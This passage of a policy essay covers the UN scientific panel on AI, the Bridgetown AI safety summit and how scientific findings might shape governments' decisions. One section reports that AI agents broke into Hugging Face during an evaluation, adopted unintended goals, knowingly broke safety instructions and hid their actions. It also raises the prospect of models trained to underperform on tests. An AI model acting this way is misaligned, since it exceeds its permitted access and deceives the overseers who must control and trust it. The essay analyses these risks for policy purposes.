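The simplest explanation is that the submissions came from different groups. Most UN member states are developing countries, and few have the computers or specialists to do much with AI. A ranking that gives Kenya and the United States equal weight will therefore reflect the needs of countries like Kenya. The researchers, companies and campaigners who wrote the other submissions chose to take part, and many probably already work on AI risks.

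Governments also have less to gain from asking for safety rules they cannot enforce. Barbados cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can ask for money, training and computing power, which a donor might provide. Campaigners can rank safety first without having to fund a testing team.

Capacity and safety also overlap as goals. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A minister in a low-income country who asks for another team is asking for both capacity and safety, but the ranking forced respondents to treat them as competing goals.

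The Panel seems to have listened to the governments. Tanner and colleagues list three subjects that it planned to cover between annual reports: the environment, child safety, and how well different kinds of governance work. Instead, of the two briefs it had published by late November, one responded to the Hugging Face break-in and the other covered capacity-building, the governments' top priority.

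Offering governments help is a reasonable way to keep them interested. The ozone treaty made help for developing countries part of the agreement to limit CFCs. An AI agreement could similarly pay for national testing teams in return for governments sharing the teams' results and reporting incidents.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to Bridgetown

The break-in offers the best chance so far to follow a scientific finding through the UN:

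- **Mid-July 2026:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation.
- **August 26:** METR publishes the outside investigation.
- **September 21:** The UN Panel publishes a thematic brief on the incident.
- **November 23:** Guterres calls for a global framework for managing AI risk within a year.

The Panel's brief combined investigators' findings with wider research on whether AI agents pursue goals their developers did not intend. The Panel released an unedited version about ten weeks after the break-in, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), sets out the main findings.

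According to the brief, losing control of an AI system requires a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Researchers had long warned about this combination, and the Panel found that all three had occurred together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

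The brief separates what happened from what might happen later. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a reason to assume that people will stay in control. This makes it harder to dismiss as alarmist. But its evidence about the agents' motives comes from a single incident, which outsiders had investigated only briefly.

Two days after the brief came out, Guterres said "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He also said nobody could ignore the concerns of people on the front lines of the technology.

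His fullest response came two months later at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him as asking states to develop a framework "within the next year", "backed by independent and credible oversight". Speaking to reporters at the close, he made the weaker request that states "begin discussions" on a framework, which a government could satisfy by holding a meeting.

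Guterres's framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. It would also help every country put these into practice. Gill describes it as something countries can use to build their own safety infrastructure, not a treaty or regulation.

The proposal came a little over four months after the break-in, which is very fast for the UN, but the timing does not show that the Panel's brief caused it. The brief reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity use independent scrutiny, which fits with Guterres's request for independent oversight. He also had other reasons to act. AI companies were warning about their own systems, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Finland's minister said that the summit had heeded that call, according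 to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The brief probably had the modest effect of making the proposal easier to defend.

### What Bridgetown committed states to do

The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not bind any state, and its organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome.

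Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the document as a political appeal by the hosts, with no firm promises of money. The proposed global fund for AI capacity has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the document names no donors. It is also unclear which states will formally support the appeal. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

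The framework may also lack a champion, because Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to hold governments to a deadline in November 2027.

Two leaders suggested ways to make such promises more binding. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants her government to buy an AI model only if it can cut the model off in an emergency.

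Mottley's idea could give scientific findings consequences without a treaty. A government's contract with a developer could let the government suspend a model if a named outside body reports a serious danger. Barbados alone is a small customer, so a developer might refuse. If 15 Caribbean governments used the same clause, a developer that refused would lose more business. The governments would have to choose the outside body carefully, because a false alarm could shut down a service that hospitals rely on.

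### Should the Panel make recommendations?

The Panel's reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which Bengio defends as a way to keep politics out of the evidence. If a scientist reports that a safeguard failed, readers can check her claim against the facts. If she also calls for a ban, they may wonder whether she chose her facts to support it. The United States already opposes the Panel, and recommendations would give other governments a reason to oppose it too.

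The opposing argument is that findings without policy options are easy to ignore. A minister can welcome a report on AI agents and then do nothing, because it contains no recommendation that she could be criticised for ignoring. Gill said before the Bridgetown summit that "action must catch up with the analysis". Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, likewise argues that we already have the roadmap for dealing with the risks. If they are right, another careful description of the problem will not help much.

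Britain's Climate Change Committee shows that recommendations can influence what a government decides. Parliament could adopt the net-zero target quickly partly because the committee had proposed a specific number and date. But recommendations can also provoke a political backlash. In October 2025 the opposition Conservative Party promised to repeal the law that created the committee. The UN Panel would be more vulnerable to a backlash than the committee, since it isn't backed by law and depends on donors.

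What happened between the September brief and Bridgetown gives some support to both sides. The Panel made no recommendation, and Guterres turned some of its themes into a proposal. This division of labour is sensible because he could take the political criticism while the scientists stayed out of the politics. But the proposal leaves out the finding that worried the Panel most. None of the elements that allAfrica lists mentions how developers train their agents. Guterres could borrow the already familiar idea of independent evaluation, but the Panel had given him nothing comparable on training.

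The ozone treaty's scientists estimate what different limits would achieve, but do not tell governments which to adopt. Their 2006 assessment estimated how much sooner the ozone layer would recover if countries phased out various groups of chemicals faster. In 2007 governments brought forward the phase-out of one of those groups by ten years.

Within its mandate, the UN Panel could similarly set out several ways to reduce a risk, with the evidence for each, its likely cost and who would have to act. For AI agents that hide their actions, for example, it could compare changes to training, closer monitoring, and limits on what the agents can access. It couldn't match the precision of the ozone estimates, and choosing which options to list would still involve judgement. But governments that chose none of the options would have to explain why.

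### Pressure on the scientists

A finding that triggers a rule gives companies and governments a strong reason to attack the scientists who make it. For example, Monsanto, which sold the best-known glyphosate weedkiller, sued unsuccessfully to stop California from listing the chemical. The company and several farming groups then sued over the warning labels, which a federal judge blocked in 2018. The chairman of the US House science committee questioned whether taxpayers should keep funding IARC, and the committee held a hearing on the agency's work.

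IARC was attacked partly because of California's rule and partly because cancer patients were using its finding in lawsuits against Monsanto. Some of the criticism had merit. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people actually encounter, yet California used the finding as the basis for a public warning. Most regulators that have studied glyphosate consider it unlikely to cause cancer in normal use.

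Governing bodies could easily make the same mistake with AI. A test may show that a model can carry out a cyberattack in a laboratory without showing that anyone is likely to use it that way. A rule banning every model that passed the test might ban some that are safe enough with good safeguards. It would also give developers more reason to train models to do badly on the test.

Scientists may also change their behaviour. If an alert could remove a popular model from the European market, some will want much stronger evidence before sending one. That caution is partly healthy, but it could delay a warning until after the harm has occurred.

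A weak link between findings and decisions does not fully protect scientists from political pressure either. The climate panel's reports don't oblige any government to act, but in 2001 ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the panel's chair, Robert Watson, could be replaced. The Bush administration supported a rival candidate, and governments voted Watson out the next year.

The EU's procedure handles this fairly well. Its scientists decide only whether to raise an alarm, and the Commission decides how to respond. The first consequence is usually a request for documents, which a developer has less reason to fight than a ban. Developers would still lobby, but mostly against the Commission, which has lawyers and a press office to handle it.

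A duty to reply is the strongest link that looks achievable soon between the UN Panel's findings and governments' decisions. Governments would have to state publicly which findings they accept and what they intend to do, though they would still make the decisions. The General Assembly is unlikely to impose this duty by May 2027, but governments could reply voluntarily. Norway and Finland could start by replying in writing to the Panel's next annual report before the New York session, and ask the other states that signed their call to do the same.
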